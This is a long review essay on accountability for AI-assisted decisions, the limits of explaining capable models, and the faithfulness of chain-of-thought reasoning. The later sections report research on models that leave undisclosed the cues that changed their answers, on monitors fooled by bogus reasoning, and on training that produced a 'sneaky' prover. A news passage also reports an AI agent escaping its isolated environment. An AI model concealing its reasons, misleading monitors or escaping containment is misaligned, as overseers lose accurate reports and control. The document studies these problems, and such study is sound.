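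John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or harms someone. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients may have to live with her choice for the rest of her life. Handing it to a machine could spare her that. But someone still has to decide what the machine should count, such as age or the chance of survival. If that person also refuses responsibility for the choice, the family of the patient who died has nobody to ask about it.

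Much of the disagreement is over what people have to be responsible for. If someone only has to take responsibility for the risk of using a system, few gaps in responsibility remain. But the three-part aim also requires a person to decide each particular case. A hospital could compensate every patient its AI harms and still have no person making the decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

Organizations under pressure to name someone responsible may pick the nearest human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the automated system and the company that built it.

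One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to work out what was wrong while controlling the plane, and they stalled it. They made serious errors, but blaming the crash on those errors alone ignores that the automation had left them to handle the hardest few minutes of the flight with little preparation.

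The officer in Sparrow's example risks the same treatment. Sparrow accepts that an army could declare her responsible, but she would then face punishment for something she couldn't control. The crumple zone also gives companies a bad reason to keep a human in the process. A radiologist with 20 seconds per scan adds little to accuracy, but her signature may protect the hospital or the AI's maker in a lawsuit.

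### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on such weapons. The talks have not produced an agreed definition, and the United States has criticized the idea as subjective and ambiguous.

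The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in 2018, building on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour traces back to at least one person who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who recognizes that others may rightly hold her responsible.

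An AI fails the tracking condition if it reports a torn ligament because the scanner printed an "urgent" marker. A radiologist reports a tear because the ligament is torn, but the AI might change its finding if someone removed the marker, even though the ligament hadn't changed. The system fails the tracing condition if the developers understand the AI but not how the hospital uses it, while the radiologist knows only the 95% accuracy claimed in the sales brochure.

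A system can meet both conditions, and so be under meaningful human control, without a person making or approving each decision. An airbag fires before anyone can react, but it responds to the reason people want it, and its engineers understand it and can answer for it. The conditions also don't specify whose reasons count. If a hospital manager wants more scans per hour and a doctor wants fewer missed tears, a system that perfectly tracks the manager's reasons may work against the doctor's.

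### From responsibility to explanation

Kevin Baum and colleagues connect responsibility with the demand for explanations. Their argument runs:

1. To avoid a responsibility gap, there often has to be a human in the loop who is directly responsible for the particular decision.
2. She is responsible for it only if she knows enough about what she is doing.
3. If her decision rests on an AI's recommendation, she doesn't know enough unless she can find out why the AI made it.
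4. She therefore needs an explanation, and the most suitable kind gives reasons that she can weigh against her own.

When a human and an AI disagree, an explanation gives the human something to check. For example, a radiologist might see an intact ligament where the AI reports a tear. Without an explanation, she can only trust either herself or the AI. If the AI points to interrupted fibres in a particular image, she can look again and find either a tear she missed or a shadow that the AI mistook for one.

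The third premise is open to doubt, because she might know enough from the AI's record. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of knees, she is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and she is wrong on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of scans. She is right and the AI is wrong on 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. So when they disagree, the AI is right 9.5 times out of 14, or about 68% of the time. That gives her a reason to accept its finding, and she could explain this reason to a patient. But if she always follows the AI, she will be wrong in nearly a third of the disagreements and unable to tell which ones.

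An explanation could help her do better. Like the highlighted patch, it doesn't have to be faithful if it leads her to something she can check herself. A loan officer, by contrast, might read that an applicant is unlikely to repay because she changes jobs often. He can confirm that she changes jobs, but he can't tell from her file whether she will repay. If the network actually reacted to her postcode, the explanation hides the fact he most needed. On this argument, a person needs checkable reasons when she can judge the result herself and faithful ones when she can't.

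Herrmann reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the need to intervene. A driver who doesn't know how an automatic parking system works can still stop it from rolling over a tree's roots. But it helps her to know whether the car has no sensor for such places or just has a dirty camera. She could clean the camera, but without a sensor she would have to watch for every tree.

### Three test cases

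If a clerk in a benefits office has to sign 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has about 58 seconds for each, even without breaks. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, she can read at most 48 and has to sign the other 452 on trust. She has formal authority over all 500 claims but effective control over at most 48. If one of the unread files leads to a scandal, she could easily be blamed for a decision she didn't control. She may deserve some blame for signing what she hadn't read, but the manager who set the quota deserves more. Whether her signature legally counts as human involvement is a separate question. The office would be more honest if it treated the unread claims as automated decisions and named the manager who answers for them.

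*The expert who defers.* Another radiologist knows that the AI is better than she is at finding small tears. She confirms that the hospital tested it on scans like today's, then accepts its finding without forming her own view. Family doctors do much the same when they rely on a laboratory's blood test. Her decision is to rely on the AI, and she can justify it from the test results. It remains hers as long as she would stop relying on the AI for a good reason, such as a blurred image or a metal implant. If she would sign regardless, she has almost no control over the decision. Even when her reliance is justified, she can tell the patient why she trusted the finding but not what in the scan supports it.

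*The policymaker.* An official decides that the benefits office will pay every claim that an AI scores above 70 and refuse the rest. She never sees a claim. If tests show that 2% of decisions will be wrong and the office handles 20,000 claims a year, she has accepted about 400 wrong decisions a year, and others can ask her why she didn't choose a different score or a better system. She makes the rule, so the tracing condition is met if she understands the AI well enough. But no person decides any individual claim. If someone mistypes a claimant's income, the claimant needs a different official with the authority and time to correct it.

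Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This gives victims someone to hold to account and gives her a strong motive to be careful, but it doesn't give her any knowledge of the system or control over it. If she agrees without either, she has volunteered to be a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she neither understands nor controls.

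### Reasons to keep decisions human, and reasons not to

The argument from answerability is that people harmed by a decision should be able to question someone who can give reasons for it and face consequences. This supports leaving decisions to humans only where the human has effective control, because otherwise she can't give the real reasons for the decision and couldn't have made a better one.

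Legitimacy is a separate issue that concerns who has the right to decide. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares rule by AI to autocracy. Amodei argues that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This argument applies to laws, taxes and wars, where people disagree about what to aim for and each has a claim to be heard. It has little bearing on factual questions, such as whether a ligament is torn.

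A third reason is safety. Developers can't yet be sure that an AI's goals match what people want, a problem known as alignment, so a human who can stop the system limits the damage if they don't. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its isolated environment. This reason will weaken if alignment improves, and it covers only failures that somebody notices in time.

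The main argument against leaving decisions with people is that people make mistakes and have prejudices. Supporters of handing over decisions often cite self-driving cars. If these cars crash less often than human drivers, requiring people to drive leads to more deaths. Similarly, if a loan officer marks down applicants for their accents and the bank's AI system treats them fairly, leaving the decision to the officer is unfair to those applicants. Where the AI is better and human changes to its decisions reduce accuracy, keeping a person in charge harms some of the people those decisions affect.

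This argument is persuasive when people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it, as with crashes, but weaker when they don't. Nobody can measure afterward whether a city should have built a school or a clinic, so nobody can establish that an AI is better at choosing. Competition may also leave people no choice about handing decisions to AI. Sparrow expects that once one country has weapons that work without human approval, the others will want them too. OpenAI similarly wants shared rules for AI companies so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

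### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported on a view that her sources described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. She cited Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

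Leaders of rival companies had been speaking against the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on a Harvard lecture. The consensus it describes is that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the consensus exists because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, though he told Mills that some people do.

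An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and wrote that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished handing government to AI, which he called "a terrible idea", from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei's view on tasks is "mixed" and that he would accept limits on how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems.

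*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objects that a democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, which nobody voted for.

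On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. As Constantin notes, the post doesn't specify where that limit lies, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen if one didn't.

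The two companies' stated positions are close. Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Both companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, so the practical disagreement is over which tasks to automate and how far. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough for passing laws and driving cars, but many decisions involve both. An AI that handles a benefits claim from start to finish completes a task and also exercises the state's power over the claimant.

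People could also lose control without handing government over to AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Parliaments might still have full formal authority and vote on every law, but understand little of what they were voting for.

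## Mathematical limits on explaining capable systems

A radiologist with effective control over her reports would ideally know exactly how the AI arrives at its findings. Whether anyone could write that down briefly enough to read is partly a mathematical question. Researchers have recently proved theorems about it, using length as their main measure of complexity.

### Complexity as the length of a program

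The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The digits 01 repeated a million times fill two million characters, but a one-line program can print them, so their complexity is tiny. Two million coin flips, recorded as zeros and ones, almost certainly have no such short program, because there are too few short programs to produce every sequence. Sequences of any given length outnumber the programs more than ten bits shorter (a bit is a single zero or one) by over a thousand to one, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can have such a program.

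The choice of programming language makes little difference, because switching languages changes any complexity by at most the length of a fixed program that translates one language into the other.

No program can calculate the complexity of every sequence. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first sequence with a complexity above a billion bits. The sequence would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity.

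### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function, a rule that gives an output for every input. An explanation is another function that imitates the first and people can understand. Since "understand" has no precise definition, Rao limits the explanation's complexity instead, for example to 2,000 bits. The list of rules that the bank trained to imitate its neural network is an explanation in this sense.

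Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. With made-up numbers, the proof runs:

1. Suppose the network has a complexity of 50,000 bits and the rules have a complexity of 2,000, and the two agree on every possible applicant.
2. They are then the same function, because a function is fully defined by its output for each input.
3. The 2,000-bit program for the rules therefore computes the network's function as well.
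4. The network's complexity is then at most 2,000 bits, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the rules give the wrong result for at least one possible applicant, but not that such errors are frequent or important. The only error may involve someone who would never apply, with an income of 3 and debts of nine billion.

A network's complexity is also different from its size. If a network with millions of internal numbers learned the bank's one-line lending formula, its complexity would be tiny and the formula would explain it perfectly.

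The minimum length of an accurate explanation also depends on the number of inputs. If a model's output changes gradually, someone can always explain it with a table that divides each input's range into slices and lists one output for every combination. With ten slices per input, the table needs 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10²⁰ for 20. Rao takes this as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain, but such models can have shorter explanations, such as a one-line formula that adds up 20 inputs. The table also shrinks if real cases cover only a small part of what is possible. In Rao's example, 1,000 measurements vary in only about ten independent ways, so the table needs about ten dimensions instead of 1,000.

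### Better prospects for local explanations

Local explanations cover only cases similar to a given one. For applicants like the rejected woman, the best simple local explanation is at least as accurate as the best equally simple explanation for everyone, because any explanation that covers everyone also covers them.

It may be far more accurate. Suppose the network's score never changes by more than one point when income changes by 1,000. Then "the score is about 37" is right to within two points for everyone whose income is within 2,000 of hers and who matches her in other respects. Rao's proof relies on this kind of explanation, which is short and accurate but doesn't tell her what to change.

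Rao also claims that local explanations stay short even when the neighbourhood is larger. The proof assumes that a short program can return the right value for every part of the neighbourhood without storing those values, but in general it can't.

### Rao's trilemma for regulators

Rao also argues that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capability, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error together. If capability is unrestricted, some models will be too complex for a person to understand. Any explanation simple enough for people to understand will differ from such a model somewhere, and its error won't be negligible. Regulators can limit model complexity, accept a stated amount of error or give up on explanations that people can understand. Rao recommends setting stricter error limits for riskier uses and asking for different explanations for different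 purposes.

Rao's proof measures error by the largest mismatch on any input, and its conclusion depends heavily on that choice. By that measure, rules that misjudge one applicant in a billion are as bad as rules that misjudge half of them. A regulator who cares about average error could accept the first set, and the theorem doesn't show that such rules are impossible.

A capable system can also have low complexity. A program that plays perfect chess by exploring every possible continuation would be only a few pages long, although no computer could finish running it. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low because the measure ignores running time. Someone could read the whole program and still have no manageable explanation of why it chose a particular move.

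Rao suspects that the European Union's AI Act contradicts itself by requiring high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But the Act, as Rao quotes it, requires "sufficient transparency". The theorem rules out only complete transparency, and only for models that are complex enough.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much stronger conclusion. Cheng argues that if people could fully describe a language model with readable rules, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written program that was popular in the 1980s. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. This doesn't follow, because rules that exactly matched a language model would be just as capable as the model, even though the expert systems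 that people managed to write were weaker. Rao's theorem implies that such rules would have to be as complex as the model, so we should expect them to be long, but it gives no reason to think that the valuable part of a model is the part nobody can explain.

### Performance and the length of an explanation

Rao's theorem doesn't depend on how well the model performs, and a very complex model can be useless, such as a network that has memorized random answers. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) account for performance. They prove that an AI and its explanation can't meet all four of these conditions at once: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful.

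Prediction loss measures a model's performance. The model gives a probability to each possible output, and its loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, three bits if it was 1/8, and zero if it was 1.

Their standard for faithfulness is strict. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every output, as precisely as anyone likes. Apart from some small terms, the result is:

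prediction loss + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output, given the input

A story about sending a message shows why. Suppose Ana wants to send Ben the correct output for an input they both know.

1. Ana sends Ben a completely faithful explanation of the model.
2. Ben runs it through the fixed program and gets the model's probability for every possible output.
3. Ana and Ben use those probabilities to build the same codebook, which has short codes for likely outputs and long codes for unlikely ones. An output with a probability of 1/8 gets a code of about three bits, so the length of the code roughly equals the loss.
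4. Ana sends the code for the correct output, and Ben looks it up.

The explanation and the code, along with Ben's decoding software, make up a program that produces the correct output from the input. It can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is the output's Kolmogorov complexity given the input. In symbols, if the model gives the correct output *y* a probability of *Q* for the input *x*, and the explanation is ℓ bits long, then

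−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) − *c*

The logarithm of ℓ accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the code begins. The constant *c* accounts for Ben's software and is the same for every model, input and output. The inequality also holds on average over many inputs.

### An example in bits

Suppose an AI receives a list of a million names and has to return each person's phone number. Each number has ten random digits, so specifying it takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33.2 bits. The correct output therefore has a complexity of about 33.2 million bits. Suzuki and Wang use an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, or about 7,700 bits a minute.

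| What the model knows | Prediction loss | Minimum length of a completely faithful explanation | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit | 0 | 33.2 million bits | 72 hours |
| The first three digits of each number | 23.3 million bits | About 10 million bits | 22 hours |
| Nothing | 33.2 million bits | About 0 | Almost none |

Each bit of performance the model gains adds one bit to the minimum length of its explanation. If the model has no information about the numbers, "all numbers are equally likely" is a complete and faithful explanation, but the shortest complete explanation of a perfect model is essentially the phone book.

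A language model has a complete explanation if its developers publish its code and its weights, the model's internal numbers. Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small model with seven billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. Someone reading day and night would need about seven years to get through them. But this length is only an upper limit on how long a complete explanation needs to be. The minimum length set by the inequality may be far lower.

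### What the inequality leaves open

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the task. The advice is sensible, and an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, an explanation that correctly traces one finding to the scanner's "urgent" marker is useful, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. The theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave the limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

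The inequality also barely constrains explanations of a single short output. It can never require an explanation much longer than the output, because the explanation could include the output word for word. For one name in the phone book, the minimum is about 33 bits, the length of the phone number. For a yes-or-no finding on one knee, it is about one bit, which is much smaller than the constant *c*. "97% torn, 3% intact" counts as a completely faithful explanation of the AI's response to one scan because it gives the model's probabilities, even though it doesn't tell the radiologist why the AI produced them. The theorem limits complete accounts of how a model handles many cases, or of very long outputs.

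Noise weakens the inequality further. Suppose a model has to predict 1,000 fair coin flips. The correct output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and even the best possible forecast has a loss of 1,000 bits, so the inequality is satisfied however short the explanation is. It matters only when the right answers are predictable but predicting them takes a lot of information, as with the phone numbers.

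Kolmogorov complexity can't be calculated for real tasks. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex in this sense, and point out that no program wrote well before large language models. That seems plausible to me, at least for systems that answer questions about millions of unrelated facts. Someone still has to measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing a model that its doctors can follow, because the hypothesis doesn't provide that figure.

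A long explanation may also be usable if people can look up the part they need, as they do in a phone book. Some researchers hope to explain neural networks this way, by dividing them into parts that people can understand separately. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures such an explanation by adding the complexity of describing how the parts fit together to the complexity of interpreting each part. The total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, whereas Suzuki and Wang's result gives a lower bound. For a radiologist who needs only one part at a time, the total matters less than being able to find the right part.

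### The limits of feature-importance charts

Short, partial explanations can fail for a different reason. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies the methods behind feature-importance charts like the rejected loan applicant's. Two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear. Complete here means that the bars add up to the difference between her score and a baseline, such as the average applicant's score. Linear means that if a model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, each bar depends only on its own input.

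On her chart, income accounted for five of the eight points by which she trailed the average applicant, who earned 40,000 to her 35,000. She may want to know whether earning 1,000 more would help. Two networks could treat debt and time in the job identically but differ on income. In the first, each extra 1,000 adds a point. In the second, the score falls by two points between 35,000 and 36,000, then rises by seven between 36,000 and 40,000. Income puts her five points behind in both, so her charts are identical, but earning 1,000 more would raise her score by one point in the first network and lower it by two in the second.

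Bilodeau and colleagues prove that models as flexible as ordinary neural networks always include such pairs, for any two kinds of behaviour she wants to tell apart near her case. No way of reading the chart can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. If a method is guaranteed to recognize a helpful raise 80% of the time, it can be guaranteed to recognize a harmful one at most 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing "helpful" at random 80% of the time.

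This is also a worst-case result, and the charts might be more reliable for real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the charts showed which way to change an input and whether the output depended on that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests used single pixels, which are harder for the methods than a whole patch of a scan.

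The problem can sometimes be avoided. The charts are correct for linear models such as the bank's one-line formula. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, but that scoring them in groups can work. The most direct solution is to rerun the model with changed inputs, such as the applicant's income set to 36,000. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model relies on any of ten pixels where a watermark appears, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting such reliance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, so this method works best for narrow questions.

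None of these theorems includes a person who makes a decision. In Rao's trilemma, human understanding is just a limit on the number of bits, and the reader in Suzuki and Wang's proof only has to decode a message. The results therefore concern only whether a system can be both capable and explainable.

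## How well today's capable models can be explained

A bank or hospital that chooses a model its staff can follow may lose some accuracy, and how much depends mostly on the kind of data. When the inputs are columns in a table, such as income and debt, the loss is often small and sometimes zero. For open-ended work with images and language, no interpretable model comes close to the best opaque ones, and people have to rely on partial explanations.

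### Predictions from tables

Rudin, who wants high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models, denies that such models are generally less accurate. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate whether the police would arrest a defendant again. Its formula is a trade secret and may draw on more than a hundred facts about the defendant. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search the county's records for a short list of rules. It found one that predicts a new arrest within two years for any defendant who is:

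- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can apply them in seconds, and a defence lawyer can see that being male counts against a young defendant and object to it.

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the underlying idea a name in 2001. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime, because very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Rudin builds an argument on it:

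1. In many tables, the outcome depends partly on things nobody recorded.
2. No model can predict that part, so many different models end up close to the same ceiling.
3. If a large and varied set of models is close to the ceiling, it probably includes a simple one.
4. People should therefore look for a simple model before they accept an opaque one.

Illness and divorce, for instance, cause some borrowers to default, and application forms don't predict either. A three-term formula may then score within a point of a network with millions of parameters, because neither model can predict those defaults. The third step is a matter of probability, and finding the simple model can still take a lot of computing. The argument also fails when the inputs fully determine a complicated answer, as in a phone book, where each entry has a definite number but no short formula comes close to reproducing the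 list.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. Their interpretable model has a curve for each input, such as age, and adds up the heights of the curves and some terms for pairs of inputs. The score below is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

| Model | Can a person follow it? | Score |
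|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | Yes | 0.843 |
| Curves plus pairs of inputs | Yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted decision trees | No | 0.849 |

The interpretable model also exposed a dangerous pattern in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients most in need of treatment. Doctors could spot the asthma term in the model and remove it. An opaque model trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern without anybody noticing.

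A larger comparison in 2024 had a similar result. Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven models built from such curves against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tables of data. After 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Opaque methods have improved since then. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. An interpretable model that matches the older methods may therefore not match the newest ones. A bank can check this for its own loans, at little expense, by training both kinds of model and comparing them. If the interpretable model scores half a point lower, the bank knows how much performance it would give up to have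 a formula it can show to applicants.

### Why images and language are harder

Unlike income or debt, a single pixel means nothing on its own. The rule "report a ligament tear if the pixel in row 212 is dark" is easy to read but useless, because the ligament will be somewhere else in the next scan. A neural network first combines pixels into edges, textures and shapes, and people can't follow that step.

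Rudin's group has tried to keep the later steps readable. It built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of stored pictures, and that show which parts match, with little loss of accuracy. But the network still determines what counts as a match, so people can misread one just as they misread the highlighted shovel.

Language models are hard to explain because of their output as well as their input. The bank's model returns one score, whereas a language model drafting a treatment plan could produce any of a vast number of texts. Nobody has built an interpretable model that can draft such a plan, so a hospital considering Rudin's advice can either narrow the task or explain an opaque model as well as it can.

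### Testing stated reasoning

The most readable explanation that a language model offers is its stated reasoning. Researchers usually test whether it is faithful by planting a cue:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, the remark probably changed its answer.
4. They read the stated reasoning. If it argues for C on the merits and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that produced the output.

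Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Newer models often get information from emails and documents they look up, as well as from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects how faithful a model's chain of thought is. They gave 15 models with publicly available weights questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a cue that revealed which side the user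 would prefer. The cue came either in the user's message or in a search result, and it was either a plain summary ("this person is conservative") or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

The stated reasoning counts as an admission only if it records a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. Noting the preference and then arguing for that side doesn't count. If 50 of 100 answers take the user's side and the reasoning records such a decision in 20 of them, the admission rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In 30 of the 100 cases, the answer took the user's side with no record of why.

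All 15 models were less likely to disclose that they had tailored their answers to a cue when it came from a search than when the same words appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 were also less likely to disclose it with raw material than with a summary. An instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between searches and messages for only seven models. For one of the seven, Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the reasoning disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

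These rates probably overstate how much the models leave out. Each question has two sides, so some answers will match the user's preference by chance, without any tailoring to admit. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. The rates also depend on which AI model graded the reasoning, since a second grader found more admissions for every model. But the second grader confirmed both gaps, and chance matches can't easily explain why moving the same words from a message to a search result makes such a difference.

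The most capable commercial models have similar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for the model, describes a test in which a patient's opinion accompanies a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's stated reasoning looked independent of it. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

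A radiologist could easily run into this problem. Suppose her AI reads the patient's file along with the scan, and the file contains an email from the surgeon saying he expects a tear. The AI might report a tear and describe interrupted fibres. She would take that as an independent opinion, even though it was partly based on the surgeon's.

### Why faithful reasoning may not help a monitor

Companies also use stated reasoning for monitoring, in which a person or a second AI reads it to detect errors or misconduct. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show with two experiments that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish usefulness for monitoring, or vice versa.

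In one experiment, models looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in one model's internal numbers that was associated with identifying a flaw, and removed it. The model's verdict changed on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns instead. This is modest evidence that the step the model described helped to produce its answer. The researchers also asked a jury of three AI models to grade the analyses. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, but its grades were exactly right for only 42% of the analyses, while grading every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%.

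One analysis claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. The flaw didn't exist, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it. Missing information can't explain the jury's mistake, because the jury had the reasoning and failed to detect that it was bad.

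The other experiment had the opposite result. Models sometimes changed a factual answer after a hint from an authority, and a monitor correctly identified when they had. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, and seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism inside the model. The monitor's success therefore gave no evidence that the stated reasoning was faithful, or even that it was useful.

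A hospital that buys an AI needs both kinds of evidence for the text its staff will read. Li and colleagues distinguish a model's raw reasoning from the summaries that some companies show instead. A summary may leave out hesitation and backtracking that a radiologist could use to judge how certain a finding is.

### The cost of legibility

Reasoning can also be correct but too hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to evaluate.

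The researchers then trained the model, which they called the prover, together with a smaller model, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns rewards for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and still convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the cycle repeats.

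The sneaky role is meant to make the verifier harder to fool, so that the helpful prover can't get solutions accepted by sounding confident. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only a small AI had checked them in training. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training produced a model that is good at making wrong answers look right.

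Making the model more legible also made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this loss in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by giving the two jobs to different models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer.

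| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both jobs | 22.3% |

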